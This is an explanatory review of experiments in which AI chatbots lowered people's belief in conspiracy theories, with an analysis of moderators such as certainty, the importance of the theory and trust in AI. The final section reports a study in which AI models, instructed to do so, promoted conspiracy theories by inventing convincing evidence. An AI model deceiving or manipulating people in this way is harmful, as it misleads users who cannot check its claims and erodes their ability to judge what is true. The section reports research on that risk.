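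An analysis of the AI's individual claims suggests that reasoning matters at least as much as specific facts. Across both studies, each extra 10 percentage points of logical argument in a conversation was associated with a further 1.5-point fall in belief (0.4 to 2.6). One such argument was that a faked moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. The same increase in the share of specific facts was not clearly associated with a larger fall (0.3 points, −0.2 to 0.7). However, the researchers did not assign these shares at random, and some theories may be easier to refute by logic.

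Presenting facts may not be the only way an AI can weaken conspiracy beliefs. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot asked believers to reflect on what was uncertain about their theory, and they were less convinced of it afterwards.

### Certainty, importance and trust

Before the conversation, participants in Study 2 answered questions about their belief and themselves. The next table shows how the effect of the full conversation, compared with the control group, varied with their answers. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation (SD) below and above the average.

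| Measured beforehand | Effect if low | Effect if high | Change per SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the theory is true | 14.1 | 12.3 | −0.9 (−3.8 to 2.0) |
| Importance of the theory to one's worldview | 15.8 | 11.0 | −2.4 (−5.4 to 0.6) |
| Trust in generative AI | 11.3 | 15.2 | +1.9 (−1.2 to 5.0) |
| How many friends and relatives agree | 14.3 | 10.7 | −1.8 (−4.8 to 1.2) |
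| Prior exposure to counterarguments | 13.8 | 12.4 | −0.7 (−3.5 to 2.1) |
| Had seriously considered being wrong | 10.7 | 16.2 | +2.7 (0.1 to 5.4) |
| Found past counterarguments weak | 16.4 | 9.4 | −3.5 (−6.4 to −0.6) |

Every effect in the middle columns is well above zero, so none of these characteristics made people immune. It is harder to say whether they made people more or less responsive, because most of the intervals include both no change and a substantial change.

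A belief can be strong because someone is sure of it or because it matters to them, and these seem to have different consequences. Certainty made little difference to how far the conversation moved people. The most precise estimate, from the larger 2024 experiment, is a change of −0.1 points per SD of certainty (−2.0 to 1.8), where an SD is about 15 points. By contrast, in the source-reliability model described earlier, someone who is 99% sure of a claim moves much less than someone who is 90% sure. But that model concerns a bare verdict of "true" or "false", and the AI gave reasons. People who put a slider at 100 may also still have some doubt.

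The effect is probably smaller for people who consider their theory important. In Study 2, people who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world moved 9.8 points relative to the control group (5.2 to 14.4), and everyone else moved 14.7 (11.2 to 18.1). The change in effect per SD of importance was not statistically significant in that study, but the larger 2024 experiment gave a similar and more precise estimate of −3.1 (−5.0 to −1.2). The precision-weighted average of the two is about −2.9 (−4.5 to −1.3). At the top of the importance scale, Costello and colleagues found an effect of 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4).

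Motivated reasoning would explain this, since people have more to lose by giving up a theory that matters to them. Prior knowledge could also explain it, since these people have probably read more about the theory and know more arguments for it than an AI can answer in three rounds. None of these experiments measured how much people knew about their theory, so they can't separate the two explanations.

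The effect was larger among people who trusted generative AI more, but Study 2 was too small to detect this on its own. In that study, each extra point on the seven-point trust scale went with an effect 1.2 points larger, but the interval (−0.7 to 3.1) included zero, and a Bayesian test favoured no relation by about ten to one. Pooling Study 2 with the two 2024 experiments, for 2,594 people in total, gave an estimate of 2.1 points (1.3 to 3.0), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The pooled estimate lies inside Study 2's interval, so the results do not conflict.

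In the pooled data, the conversation lowered belief by 10.8 points among people with low trust in AI (9.0 to 12.5) and by 17.5 points among those with high trust (15.5 to 19.5). Trust therefore helps, but most of the effect does not depend on it. Trust in AI may also reflect a broader tendency to trust, since belief also fell more in 2024 among people who trusted institutions more. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI reduced belief even among people who thought they were talking to a human, so it can't have worked only because people defer to machines.

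### People who had heard the arguments before

How much people had already heard against their theory made no detectable difference to how much the conversation changed their minds. Someone who knows the counterarguments might be expected to change their mind less, because the AI tells them less that is new. The researchers measured this prior exposure by asking how far people agreed that they had heard many arguments against their belief and had discussed it with people who disagreed, then combining the answers.

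The interval rules out a loss of more than 3.5 points per SD, or about 7 points between people with low and high exposure, which is roughly half of the average effect. A loss of a fifth of the average effect would fit the data just as well as no loss. The questions also recorded how much people remembered hearing, but not whether it resembled what the AI told them. Someone may have had ten arguments with relatives about the moon landings without ever learning that a rod along the flag's top edge held it out.

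People's opinion of those earlier arguments may matter more than how many there were. Those who had found them weak changed their minds less, perhaps because they dismiss counterarguments in general or because they had only heard bad ones. Some may also have believed theories that were partly true, and arguments against such theories really are weaker. An AI model with web search rated about 70% of the theories in Study 1 as false or mostly false, and most of the rest as partly true or plausible.

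The conversation had a larger effect on people who had seriously considered that they might be wrong. In one of the 2024 experiments, the effect was also larger for people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence changes (3.7 points per SD, 1.0 to 6.5). But they answered the open-mindedness questions 12 days after the conversation, and having recently changed their minds may have made some of them feel open-minded.

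The researchers did not plan any of these tests in advance. After they corrected for the 12 moderators they tried in Study 2, the effect no longer varied significantly with whether participants had considered that they might be wrong (p = .45) or had found past arguments weak (p = .18). Only gender remained significant, with an effect 8.3 points larger among women than men (2.8 to 13.9). In the two 2024 experiments, however, the gap between women and men was just 0.1 and 1.0 points.

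### Party and topic

In Study 2, the conversation moved Republicans 4.5 points less than Democrats, with an interval from 10.2 points less to 1.2 points more. The result is consistent with no gap, but also with one almost as large as the average effect.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, show at least that Republicans can change their minds on a subject where party loyalty matters strongly. Their 1,802 participants were all Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Participants were less confident in those claims after a conversation in which an AI checked them than after an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among the strongest deniers, but they also had the most room to fall, and regression to the mean would tend to lower their scores most anyway. That finding is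 therefore convincing only in comparison with equally strong deniers in the control group.

How far belief fell also varied with the theory. Across both studies in *Just the Facts*, belief fell by about 21 points among people who thought the moon landings were faked and by 18 among those who thought 9/11 was an inside job. It did not fall among the 17 people whose theory concerned MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments. These figures are not compared with a control group, and when the researchers made that comparison in Study 2, the differences between topics were not significant (p = .27).

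That null result means little because each named topic had only 8 to 35 people in the full conversation and 10 to 28 in the control group. With 25 people in the conversation group and 20 in the control group, the estimated effect for a single topic would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. An AI could be twice as persuasive about the moon landings as about Jeffrey Epstein's death without this test detecting the difference.

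### How far strong beliefs gave way

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that conspiracy believers are immune to evidence. They better fit Kunda's version of motivated reasoning, in which people can believe what they like only as long as they can justify it. A message that rebuts a person's own reasons for a belief removes part of that justification.

Most people nevertheless kept believing their conspiracy theory. After the full conversation in Study 2, average belief was 65.9, still on the "true" side of the scale, and 77% of those who started above the midpoint did not fall below it. Some people in Study 1 whose belief did not fall said the AI had agreed with them, although it had argued against their theory.

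The participants were also paid volunteers on a survey website. They signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, which reduces one kind of bias, but 56% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over. All were willing to write out a theory and their reasons for believing it in a study run by academics. People who think universities are part of the conspiracy may not take such surveys, or may not reveal their theory if they do. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to theories deeply rooted in religious and ethnic prejudice, but its participants had also agreed to be in a study.

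There is less evidence that the change lasts than that it happens. *Just the Facts* measured belief only immediately after the conversation, so the two-month result comes from one experiment in 2024. Outside an experiment, believers would also have to choose to talk to an AI that argues with them, and an ordinary chatbot might agree with them instead.

### An AI that argues for the conspiracy

In the experiments described above, the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The researchers instructed the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Belief rose substantially when the AI argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against. Neither effect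 was consistently larger, although arguing against the theory produced more of the very large changes in belief.

People whose AI had promoted the theory found the AI more informative and collaborative than the others did, and reported more trust in AI. The participants had started out undecided, so these experiments can't show that an AI could convert a firm sceptic. But they change how one should interpret the importance of evidence in *Just the Facts*, because someone who can't check a claim during an eight-minute conversation responds to what looks like evidence, which an AI can invent.

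The main limit on the harm was the AI's own behavior. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. The increase in belief disappeared when the researchers corrected the false claims afterwards, but people who use such a chatbot outside an experiment may never see a correction.
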